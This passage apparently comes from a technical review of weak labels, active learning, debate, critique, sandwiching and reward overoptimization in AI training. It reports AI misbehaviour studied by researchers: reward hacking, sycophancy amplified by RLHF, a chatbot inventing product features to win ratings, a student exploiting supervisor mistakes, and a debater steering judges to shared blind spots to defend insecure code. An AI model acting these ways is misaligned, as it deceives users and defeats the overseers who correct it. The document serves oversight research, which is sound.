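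The filter works on a new benchmark in the same format, but less well when the format changes, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. A few expert labels on the new task can show how far to trust it. *Trust Functions* describes a procedure that raises the required score until the upper confidence limit on the share of wrong labels is at most 10%. In a test, this kept 16% of the weak labels. The procedure limits the errors that enter training, much as Zhang and Chaudhuri's cap on missed differences does, but it discards the rest of the examples and sends none of them to an expert.

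A developer who has no correct labels can rely on agreement between labelers instead. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) train a model to check individual steps of reasoning about biology, where expert labels for every step would be too expensive. They sort the weak labels by whether several automated labelers agree on a step and whether those labelers also agree on the 20 most similar steps. This method extends the idea of Urner and colleagues and has the same weakness, since a mistake that all the labelers make on a group of similar steps will pass both checks.

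### Sending preference comparisons to people

An LLM can cheaply make most of the comparisons between responses that developers use to train chatbots, so the question is which ones need a person. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, proceed as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair of responses.
2. A smaller reward model trains on these labels, then scores how strongly it agrees with each of them.
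3. Where the reward model firmly contradicts GPT-4o, the method reverses the label without asking anyone. People label the pairs that come next in the ranking.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the GPT-4o labels with which the old one clearly agreed. The method leaves out the doubtful ones and returns to step 2.

On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations, GPT-4o's labels agreed with the reference labels 74.7% of the time. With human labels for 6% of the data, the reward model's agreement rose to 89.6%. On summaries of Reddit posts, agreement rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the data. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as when people labeled random pairs on the conversations, and 5.3 times as large on the summaries.

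These numbers overstate the benefit of choosing the questions. Xu and colleagues also ran their method without repeating the human labels or removing GPT-4o's doubtful ones. People still labeled the selected pairs, but accuracy on the conversations rose only from 75.0% to 75.8% over five rounds, compared with 87.7% for the full method. The comparison with random pairs kept all of GPT-4o's other labels, including the doubtful ones, so it does not separate the effect of choosing the questions from that of cleaning the data.

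The reference labels are also not entirely human. Xu and colleagues considered many of the original labels mistaken, so they trained a reward model on all of them and reversed those that conflicted with its predictions, 25% for the conversations and 20% for the summaries. They treated the resulting labels as correct, arguing that a chatbot trained on them gave better responses. But a second reward model can probably learn these labels more easily than the original human ones, because they already fit a reward model. That would make 6% look sufficient when it might not be.

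The ranking can also miss systematic errors. If GPT-4o consistently prefers confident but wrong answers, the reward model learns that preference, agrees with the labels and ranks those pairs among the ones whose labels look most reliable. People check a sample of these high-ranked pairs as a precaution, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. The check can reveal that GPT-4o has misunderstood the whole task, but it will probably miss an error that affects one pair in 200.

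*Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2025) raises the question of whether the choice matters at all on such data. It also used HH-RLHF, with the 125-million-parameter language model OPT-125M as the weak labeler. This model learned from half of the human comparisons and labeled the other half. Students of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters then trained on either its labels or the human ones, and a separate reward model rated their responses. At all four sizes, students trained on the weak labels scored slightly higher, for example 4.84 against 4.63 for the smallest. When the weak labeler had learned from only a sixteenth of the human labels, the scores were almost equal, at 4.31 and 4.37. That is about 6% of the labels, the same share that Xu and colleagues needed, but here it was picked at random.

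The weak labeler chose the same response as the human labeler in only 60.6% of the comparisons. Where they differed, the separate reward model scored the weak labeler's choice higher 44.3% of the time. The disagreements were mostly over responses of similar quality, so a wrong choice did little harm. When the two labelers agreed, the chosen response was usually much better than the other.

Tao and Li see this as evidence that weak models can replace human feedback. It could equally mean that the human labels set a low standard. Xu and colleagues found that a chatbot trained on all of the original HH-RLHF preferences beat one without preference training only 51.0% of the time. Burns and colleagues measured how well students predicted people's choices and found a PGR of about 0.1 in reward modeling. A student can evidently write responses as good as those of a model trained on human labels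 while predicting individual people's choices much less well. If the "expert" labels are this noisy, paying more for them buys little extra information.

### Choosing whom to ask

So far, there has been one expert and one weak labeler. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, consider several fallible teachers who differ in reliability and cost. All of them have the same values but make random mistakes, more often when two options are close. A teacher with reliability β prefers the better option with probability

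1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)),

where the gap is the difference in value between the options. At β = 0 the teacher guesses, and at β = 50 mistakes are very rare.

A less reliable teacher can be more informative than a more reliable one, so the most reliable teacher within the budget is not always the best one to ask. In one of their examples, a system recommends conferences to a student. Papers on applications are worth 8 to the student, papers on benchmarks 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, for an average of 6.6. Another has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth 6 instead of 8, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. A nearly perfect teacher gives the same answers in both cases, because the order of the three types does not change. A teacher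 with β = 0.5 prefers application papers to benchmark papers 82% of the time if the gap is 3 and 62% of the time if it is 1. The learner can therefore estimate the gap from how often this teacher makes mistakes.

In simulations of this problem, a learner that could choose its teacher identified the best conference, while one that got a random teacher each time typically did not. The learner that could choose its teacher also decided when to ask, and it earned more than learners that asked all their questions in a fixed period at the start.

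These simulations chose the compared items at random, as did an earlier study, *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), which picks the most useful teacher for the next question without planning further ahead. Neither study shows how much the learner would gain from also choosing the questions. The problems were also tiny, with three types of paper and three conferences, because Freedman and colleagues wanted the learner to be able to calculate its beliefs exactly. How much the noisy teacher helps depends on its mistakes following the formula. If a teacher undervalues theory papers because of a prejudice, the learner will mistake the prejudice for information about the papers' value.

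### Whether the choice matters after pretraining

Choosing which questions the expert answers seems to help a pretrained model a little at best on the tasks tested so far. The one direct comparison found a gain of two points at one budget, and the much larger gains in *RLTHF* depended on repeating the human labels and removing doubtful ones. A developer with a small budget would do better to start with a prompt that shows the task and a filter for bad weak labels before refining the choice of questions.

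This advice may not hold for the tasks that matter most to alignment. Mallen and Belrose point out that their benchmarks are not reliable enough to measure accuracy above 99%. Keeping a particular security hole out of AI-written code requires an error rate much lower than 1%, and active learning theory predicts the largest savings in labels at low error rates. At the error rates tested, therefore, even an ideal learner would save only a modest share of its labels. The benchmarks also mostly test general knowledge and common sense, which pretraining covers well.

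Most of the weak labelers in these experiments are small or general-purpose models, and people may err differently. A small model often fails because a question is too hard for it, and when labeling preferences it erred mainly on close comparisons. Human reviewers might miss the same kind of flaw in every program, including simple ones. If the student learns to predict their verdict with high confidence, uncertainty sampling will leave the programs with that flaw to the reviewers and send the expert others. Mallen and Belrose say it is unclear how closely their setting resembles tasks that challenge human experts. A test would need human weak labelers and an expert who can catch their mistakes.

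## Oversight methods that make the labeler more accurate

Active learning theory treats the weak labeler's accuracy as fixed. If a resident is wrong on 5% of images, the learner can only work around those mistakes. Researchers in scalable oversight try to reduce the number of mistakes, usually by having AI systems help the judge.

*Task decomposition* splits a hard question into easier ones. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed that a person split the question, have AI assistants answer the parts, and combine the answers. The work grows with the number of parts, and so does the chance of a mistake. If a verdict on a program needs ten correct answers and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the verdict has nearly a 10% chance of being wrong.

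With *critique*, a model reads the work and points out a possible flaw, and the judge checks only that flaw. A reviewer who would never have noticed a security hole may easily confirm it once someone points to the line. Critique requires one extra reading per label and doesn't help the judge catch flaws the critic doesn't mention.

*Debate* adds a second model that answers the critic, and the two continue until they disagree about something the judge can check quickly. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a model has written a long program, and a critic says one function returns a wrong value. The model traces the function step by step. The critic disputes one step, which calls a software library, and the model cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the documentation describes a different version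 from the one in use. The judge can settle the matter by looking up the version, without understanding the program.

### What a more accurate labeler saves

An active learner can treat each of these procedures as a weak labeler that costs more and makes fewer errors. Chen's algorithm WL-AC needs expert labels roughly in proportion to the weak labeler's error rate, as long as the errors are evenly spread. Ignoring constants, a learner that needs labels for 1,000 programs would need about 100 expert audits if reviewers are wrong on 10% of the programs, and about 40 if debate reduces that to 4%. At $200 per audit, debate would save about $12,000, so it is worth using if it costs less than about $12 per program.

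The saving is less certain when the remaining errors are systematic. A resident who uses a cut-off of 0.55 instead of 0.50 and also presses the wrong key 10% of the time mislabels 14% of images. An assistant that catches every slip reduces this to 5%, but a student trained on the labels settles on 0.55 with or without this help, because the slips would have averaged out. An assistant that persuades the resident to use 0.51 but catches no slips reduces the resident's error rate only to 10.8%, yet the student's error falls from 5% to 1%.

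If an expert is available, catching the slips helps a difference classifier, because such a classifier works badly on random mistakes. But the learner still needs expert labels to find where the two cut-offs differ, and the theory behind WL-AC doesn't guarantee any reduction in expert labels when errors are this uneven.

### Sandwiching experiments

Researchers can measure how much assistance helps only on tasks where somebody knows the right answers. In a *sandwiching* experiment, non-experts supervise a model that knows more about the subject than they do. Experts who know more than the model take no part until the end, when researchers use their answers to judge how well the non-experts did.

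*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* tested participants on exam questions from many subjects and on questions about long stories they had too little time to read. When participants could chat with a language model that was often wrong, they did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the model did alone. So they must have caught some of the model's mistakes, even on subjects they knew little about.

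The model in this experiment was unreliable, but nobody had trained it to mislead. Sandwiching also works only on tasks that experts can already judge, so a developer has to assume that the results carry over to tasks that nobody can judge. The developer can make that assumption safer by testing on a subject that is just as hard but better understood. For example, designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as hard as some alignment research, but people know much more about how to judge the work.

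### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the original form of recursive debate, one debater breaks a claim into subclaims, the other chooses one to attack, and they repeat the process with that subclaim. If each claim splits into two, 20 rounds narrow an argument with a million steps to a single step that a person can check, much as in binary search. But in binary search each answer shows which half to keep, and in an *obfuscated argument* neither debater knows which half contains the flaw.

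Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test that the number is not prime, so they know one of the ten claims must be false. To find out which one, they would have to factor the number, and there is no known efficient way to do that. An opponent who picks one of ten subclaims at random in each of five rounds has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending at the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

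One earlier solution made the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. For a program, this means documenting how and why every piece of the code works. An honest debater can then always win efficiently, but the debate can no longer go straight to one small part of the argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

In the newer protocol, the opponent does not have to find the flaw. It only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The debate has two players, a *prover* and an *estimator*:

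1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes, and the prover earns a small reward to the extent that this agrees with its own answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
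4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the original claim. If the result differs from the earlier estimate in the direction the prover named, the prover gains the difference on average. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses it.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check, and the estimator's probability for that claim has to match the person's verdict.

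The prover and the estimator play a zero-sum game. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so a player caught lying late in the debate loses more than it gained in all the earlier rounds.

In the large-number example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, with each range equally likely. Each subclaim then has a 90% probability of being true, while the claim that the number is prime has a probability of zero. The prover has to bet against one of the 90% estimates. If it picks a range at random and says the estimate is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. On average, the prover gains nothing from its false claim, even though the estimator never found the factor.

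Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. Let d be the number of rounds and ρ the factor by which the stakes rise:

- *Completeness.* An honest prover that can answer all the subclaims, and that breaks the problem up in a stable way, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- *Soundness.* For every prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average earnings to s/ρ^(d+1) + η, where s is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a small margin.

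With ρ = 4 and five rounds, a prover that is always right can earn at least 1/4,096 per debate, while one that is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.8/4,096 plus the margin, so rewarding the prover for its earnings favors correct answers. This result assumes that the estimator has adapted to the prover's current strategy, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update.

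### The stability assumption

Completeness requires that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose some of the correct answers to the subclaims are reversed at random, in any combination, each with probability at most ε. The argument is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε, this changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε.

Suppose 40 of 60 studies show that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. Overturning any ten of the 40 would leave only half in support. If someone picks those ten at random, each favorable study has a 1/4 chance of being overturned and the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ = 4. In a proof with ten necessary steps, overturning any one step makes the proof fail. If that step is picked at random, each step has a 1/10 chance of being overturned, so ρ = 10.

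A dishonest estimator can exploit an unstable argument. For example, it can assign each step of a correct ten-step proof a 5% chance of being wrong, which gives the whole proof a 50% chance of being wrong. An honest prover can show only a 5-point error in any one step, even though the estimate for the whole proof is off by 50 points. The protocol cannot distinguish a delicate but correct argument from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both. This makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, since soundness does not depend on stability. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check and using debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

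The definition described here comes from the July 2026 version of the paper and limits changes in the overall probabilities of subclaims. The first version, which contained a mistake in the main theorem, limited changes in their conditional probabilities instead.

### Counting computation instead of labels

Active learning theory counts labels and assumes that each one takes the same effort. Debate theory measures how much computation the debaters need and how much of an argument a person has to check. Total human effort is the number of labels, which active learning reduces, times the effort per label, which debate reduces. In principle, a developer could therefore save more effort by combining the two.

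However, the result of one debate is less informative than a correct label, because the person judges only one small claim and the result reflects only on average whether the original answer was right. With ρ = 4 and d = 5 rounds, training needs on the order of ρ^d, or about 1,000, debates before it gets a useful signal. This is far fewer than the 100,000 needed with an opponent who attacks one of ten subclaims at random in each round.

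The debaters' computation could be a greater obstacle. Debate saves the most when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims per round, q, which requires a fairly large q. But the limit on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), because the estimator has to assign a probability to every combination of answers. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good enough estimator exists. Its procedure for building one needs the correct answers, so a developer cannot run it and has to hope that training finds a similar estimator.

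Both guarantees also assume that the person's answers in the last round are correct. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls systematic human error a major problem for debate and notes that biases are highly correlated across judges. Suppose all reviewers wrongly believe that a library function checks its input for malicious code. A prover can then defend an insecure program by leading the debate to that function, where the reviewers will rule in its favor. The agenda raises the open problem of whether the estimator could block such questions.

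### When the gap in ability grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* models oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent, using Elo ratings as in chess. In an ordinary Elo system, a player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. The paper also gives each player a rating for the particular oversight game. This rating rises with general ability, except where a model is too weak to do the task at all or is already as good at it as it can get.

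For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight is

| Game | Success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Oversight is even less likely to succeed when the systems being overseen are stronger. Code review, where a missed flaw does lasting damage, has one of the lowest success rates, and even debate fails about half the time.

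These figures are for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Adding steps makes each gap smaller but creates more chances to fail. Suppose the rules of a game favor the overseer by 400 points, and the total gap to cover is also 400 points. A single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. If the rules favor neither side, nesting lowers the success rate, from 9% with one step to 6% with two.

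### Critiques from a weaker model

A weak labeler may be able to give useful criticism even when it cannot tell whether an answer is right. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weaker model criticized the answer, and the strong model revised it. The critic could point out an overlooked condition, for instance, without knowing the solution.

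A 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy at following detailed instructions rose from 61.6% to 72.1% with a 3.8-billion-parameter critic. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. In another pair of models, the stronger one solved 45 of 60 competition math problems with a critic and 43 without, though the critic could solve only 40% of the problems itself.

Much of the improvement on instructions may come from the second attempt, not from the criticism. The experiment also tested critiques chosen because they had turned a right answer into a wrong one. When the model had 16 attempts at each task and needed only one success, it succeeded on 77.8% of the instruction tasks without critiques, 90.8% with ordinary critiques and 88.0% with the harmful ones. The content of the critiques mattered more on the science questions, where the model got 83.8% without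 critiques, 90.4% with ordinary ones and 83.3% with harmful ones.

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer without a critique as it would after seeing one. Accuracy on instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The method keeps a critique only if the revised answer is right, so it needs what amounts to an expert label for every training question. The experiments do not show whether training directly on those labels would have worked better.

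### Judging research proposals

Alignment research is hard to judge, and developers may want AI systems to do more of it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four assigned to each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference agreed with those of two others who had not been in the same discussion.

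| | All judgments | Only those made with strong confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% | 59% |
| After discussion | 49% | 68% |

Discussion alone did not increase agreement. It does seem to have made the researchers' confidence better at predicting which judgments others would share, although the 68% figure comes from only 65 comparisons. Keeping only the confident judgments has much the same effect as letting a labeler answer "I don't know", and it discards more than 80% of the comparisons.

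The final benchmark has 92 pairs for which one confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points out of five. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of about ten points. Nearly all the others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

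Fable 5 made mistakes much more often when both proposals answered the same research question. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs in which they answered the same one. Models tended to favor the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 points. The error was systematic and easy to fix, but finding it required expert labels.

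The expert labels are uncertain. If two researchers each pick the better proposal 87% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on about 77% of pairs. Even a perfect judge would then match the labels only 87% of the time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. A commenter on the release of *TASTE* doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion, and also objected that Fable 5 had little room to reason and could not search the web.

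Models do much better when an experiment can show whether they were right. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same results as the best human expert with less than half the computation. The two benchmarks measure different skills, but the contrast suggests that models are weakest on questions that only expert opinion can settle, which is where developers would most need them as judges.

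### Better labels and better generalization

Debate and critique improve the labels, while weak-to-strong training tries to learn more from bad ones. Jin and colleagues call the two approaches complementary. A developer could use debates to produce better labels and then train a strong student on them with the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, or use the student's uncertainty to decide which cases need a debate. It would also make sense to compare the two approaches, since the extra effort of a debate is worthwhile only if it improves the student more than a better training method would.

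The gains do not simply add up, because both approaches may remove the same mistakes. The resident in the earlier example rates severity 0.3 too high for everyone and is also off by 0.4 in one direction or the other, depending on the scanner. The resident's squared error is 0.25, and that of a student that cannot tell the scanners apart is 0.09. An assistant that corrects the scanner bias lowers the resident's error to 0.09 but leaves the student's unchanged. An assistant that corrects the constant bias lowers the resident's error only to 0.16 but lowers the student's to zero. A sandwiching experiment that scores only the assisted judge would therefore favor the first assistant, even though only the second improves the student.

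A more serious doubt is that a student might deliberately exploit its supervisor's mistakes. Developers can test how well a debate protocol resists this by training a model to fool the judge on questions with known answers and counting how often it succeeds. Weak-to-strong training is harder to test this way, because a student that can tell which answers people can check could generalize well on those and badly on the rest, and its test results would look the same as an honest student's.

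## Assumptions of the theory that AI training breaks

The guarantees of active learning depend on six assumptions, which hold at least roughly when a resident and a physician label images. AI training breaks all six to some degree. Developers can fix some of the resulting problems, mostly by paying for more expert labels, but others have no known fix.

### Somebody knows the right answer

Every method that removes a weak labeler's systematic errors, such as Zhang and Chaudhuri's difference classifier or Chen's corrected loss, treats the expert's labels as correct. If an AI system writes a research plan that nobody can evaluate, there are no expert labels for these methods to use.

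Sometimes the right answer becomes clear later, when people see the results of a decision. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a shopping chatbot on ratings from a simulated customer, played by a larger language model. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. A purchase was worth −1 to the customer if the product lacked the feature they needed, and up to 1 if it was the cheapest suitable one. Buying nothing was worth 0. When the customer rated the chatbot right after the conversation, its ratings rose during training, but the value of the purchases fell below zero. One chatbot said that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the customer learned how the purchase had turned out before rating the chatbot, both the ratings and the value rose.

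The outcomes in this experiment were also simulated. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes are acceptable as long as nothing the chatbot says can influence them. That is plausible for a purchase, where the outcome depends on a list of product features. But simulating the outcome of a research plan that no one can evaluate would require knowledge that the evaluators lack.

Real outcomes take time, and waiting for them removes much of the benefit of choosing questions one by one. Suppose each label takes a year to arrive. Binary search among 1,000 points uses ten labels but takes ten years, because each question depends on the previous answer. Asking about all 1,000 points at once takes one year. A compromise is to ask about 31 evenly spaced points, wait, and ask about 31 more in the remaining gap, which uses 62 labels and takes two years. Some outcomes also never become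 visible. If nobody has attacked a program yet, its owner may not know that it has a security hole.

Developers can instead use easier versions of the task, as in sandwiching experiments, but the results may not carry over. In the medical example, suppose the physician can judge only images scored below 0.40. All of these are −, so cut-offs of 0.50 and 0.55 fit the physician's labels equally well. The whole disagreement region lies among images the physician cannot judge. In its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team (2025) adds that AI may be unusually easy to align on tasks people can easily oversee, in which case tests on those tasks would miss the failures that matter.

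Formal proof is the most reliable substitute where it applies. A computer can check a proof that a program meets a written specification without the mistakes a human reviewer would make. But people still have to write the specification, and if it does not rule out a kind of security hole, a program with that hole can pass. Proving that a whole AI system behaves as intended is much harder than proving something about one program, and UK AISI thinks it may be too hard.

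### The set of candidates is small

The proofs use the VC dimension, d, to limit the chance that a bad classifier fits the labels by luck. For large neural networks, d is at least on the order of the number of adjustable weights. With a billion weights and ε = 0.01, the simplest bound for random labeling, d/ε, gives 100 billion labels. Yet Mallen and Belrose needed at most about a thousand expert labels to bring out most of a large model's knowledge. The bound is far too high because it allows for every function the network could represent, even though pretraining has already made most of them very unlikely.

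The disagreement region is no more useful, because a network that can fit almost any set of labels can match all the labels collected so far and still label a new input either way. The candidate networks therefore disagree about nearly every input, and the learner would have to ask about nearly all of them. Zhang and Chaudhuri's test for whether an image is in the region would also require retraining the network for every image.

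In practice, researchers use the uncertainty of a single network instead, as Chen did with handwritten digits. This takes little computation, but one network can be confident about an input that another network, fitting the data equally well, would label differently. The proofs do not cover this shortcut, and it gained little in Mallen and Belrose's tests.

One way to make the theory apply again is to freeze the pretrained network and train only a linear layer on top of it. With 4,000 features, d is about 4,000, and the same bound falls to 400,000 labels. With a suitable loss, training is also *convex*, which means roughly that it can't get stuck in a solution that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. But the linear layer can't use information the frozen features leave out.

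A more ambitious repair is to work out which function training will select. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems, points out that infinitely many functions can match the training data and differ elsewhere. Which one training selects depends on details such as the network's architecture, the optimizer and the order of the data. One measure under study, the local learning coefficient, describes the complexity of the solution that training has reached rather than that of the whole hypothesis class. Researchers do not yet know how well such measures predict a model's behavior on new kinds of input, and two training runs with the same architecture can end in quite different solutions.

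### New inputs resemble the old ones

A random sample supports conclusions only about the distribution it came from. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of randomly drawn images, it will be wrong on about 1% of new images drawn the same way. Reinforcement learning changes how the inputs are drawn. As a language model learns to write answers that a reward model scores highly, it gradually moves toward answers that the reward model overrates.

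*Best-of-n* sampling, a simpler way of using a reward model, shows the problem. The language model writes n answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that 1% of the answers are bad ones that the reward model mistakenly gives its top score. With the same reward model, the developer gets such an answer 1% of the time when n = 1, about 10% of the time when n = 10, and about 63% of the time when n = 100.

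Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to define the true, or "gold", reward. It labeled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model and tracked the gold reward. The gold reward rose at first but fell with enough optimization, even as the small model's score kept rising.

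They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If D is the square root of this divergence, the gold reward under best-of-n closely follows

R = D(α − βD),

where α and β depend on the reward model. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward is 0.83 at n = 10 and peaks at 1.00 around n = 150. It then falls to 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it with an experiment at n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log D replaces the D inside the brackets.

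Random errors in the reward model explain part of this. If its score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any gain in score is a gain in gold reward. But such noise would only slow the rise in gold reward. Since the gold reward fell, some of the errors must have been of another kind, such as systematic errors that are larger on unusual answers.

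The problem also occurs in training without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. They used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward.

More comparisons allow more optimization, but only slightly more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, without constants, the attainable gain grows as

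√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. A model that optimizes up to a K well below log M misses possible gains, while one that goes far beyond it risks losing them. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data roughly doubles the safe amount of optimization and raises the attainable gain by about 40%.

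The proof treats the reward of each possible answer as a draw from a bell curve. Comparisons give no information about answers that appear in none of them, so a model can at best find the highest-reward answer among those that people compared. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the highest of many draws increases very slowly with the number of draws. It averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 draws and 3.9 for 10,000. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward for the smallest reward model, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. The data therefore hardly distinguish between √log M and log M, but both fit far better than √M.

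The problem also appears outside language models. *CriticHack* (2026) tested robot arms that had trained in simulation, some with a learned reward based on images and others with a reward for completing the task. In 26 of 120 rounds, only the arm with the learned reward failed by choosing the wrong object, while in 9 rounds only the other arm did. The learned reward still raised the success rate from 10.8% to 17.5%, compared with 20.0% for the task-completion reward.

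Optimization can also amplify a small systematic bias in human labels. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies a bias toward answers that agree with the user. Ideal training with a limit on KL divergence multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(β × reward), where β is now the strength of optimization. Suppose a model initially agrees with users' false beliefs 30% of the time, and the reward for agreeing is 0.5 higher than for correcting the user. After training, the model agrees 54% of the time at β = 2 and 76% at β = 4. A model that starts at 1% reaches 7% at β = 4. The same bias in the labels therefore does much less harm to a model that already gives the correct answer with high probability.

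Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps this behavior from increasing. To apply it, a developer must know about the bias and recognize which beliefs are false. A limit on KL divergence doesn't require this knowledge, but Gao and colleagues found that penalizing the divergence worked much like stopping training early. It did not increase the gold reward at a given distance from the original model. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

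The most general fix is to collect new labels on what the model currently produces and retrain the reward model. This is close to active learning, since the labels go where the reward model is likely to be wrong. It also escapes the log M limit in principle, because Aouad and colleagues prove that limit only for comparisons chosen without information about the rewards. They leave the adaptive case to future work, so the size of the possible saving is unknown.

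### Average error is what counts

Active learning theory bounds the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. At an error rate of 0.001, an AI agent that takes a million actions makes about 1,000 errors. That may be acceptable if each error wastes a minute, but if one of them deletes a hospital's records, the error rate is a poor measure of the harm.

Showing that failures are very rare takes an enormous number of checks. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n random checks all pass is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence that the rate is below p, this probability must be at most 5%, which requires about 3/p checks. The last column of the table assumes ten minutes per check and 2,000 working hours a year.

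| Failure rate to rule out | Checks needed if none fails | Checks needed if one fails | Work if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 3 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 2.5 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 250 years |

Choosing which cases to check can reduce the number of checks needed. If failures occur only in a recognizable 1% of cases, an overall failure rate of one in a million means a rate of one in 10,000 within that group, and 30,000 checks are enough. But the developer has to be sure that there are no failures in the other 99%, and checking those cases at random would again take about 3 million checks.

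According to Christiano's *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021), low average error is enough in low-stakes situations, where no small number of decisions matters much. People then care only about average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. For a situation to be low-stakes, AI systems must not be able to corrupt their training or take control of resources before people can retrain them.

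Formally, let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, and k the number of decisions that the system makes before it can learn from the present one. Over T decisions, the system should lose no more than about

ρk√T

compared with an aligned system. For example, suppose a bad decision costs at most $1 and k is 100. After 10,000 decisions the limit is $10,000, or $1 per decision, which is no better than the worst case. After 100 million decisions it is $1 million, or one cent per decision. If a single decision could cost $1 billion, the limit would be far too high to be of any use.

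This condition also covers changing inputs. When a new kind of input arrives, the system makes mistakes until retraining corrects them. If each mistake does little harm, so does the whole period of adjustment. The argument relies on a result about online learning, where a learner trains on cases as they arrive. If the loss is convex, the total excess loss of gradient descent, the standard training method, grows only as √T over T cases. Christiano has no such proof for neural networks, but expects them to behave similarly. The argument also needs a correct measure of how good each decision was, which again requires the missing expert.

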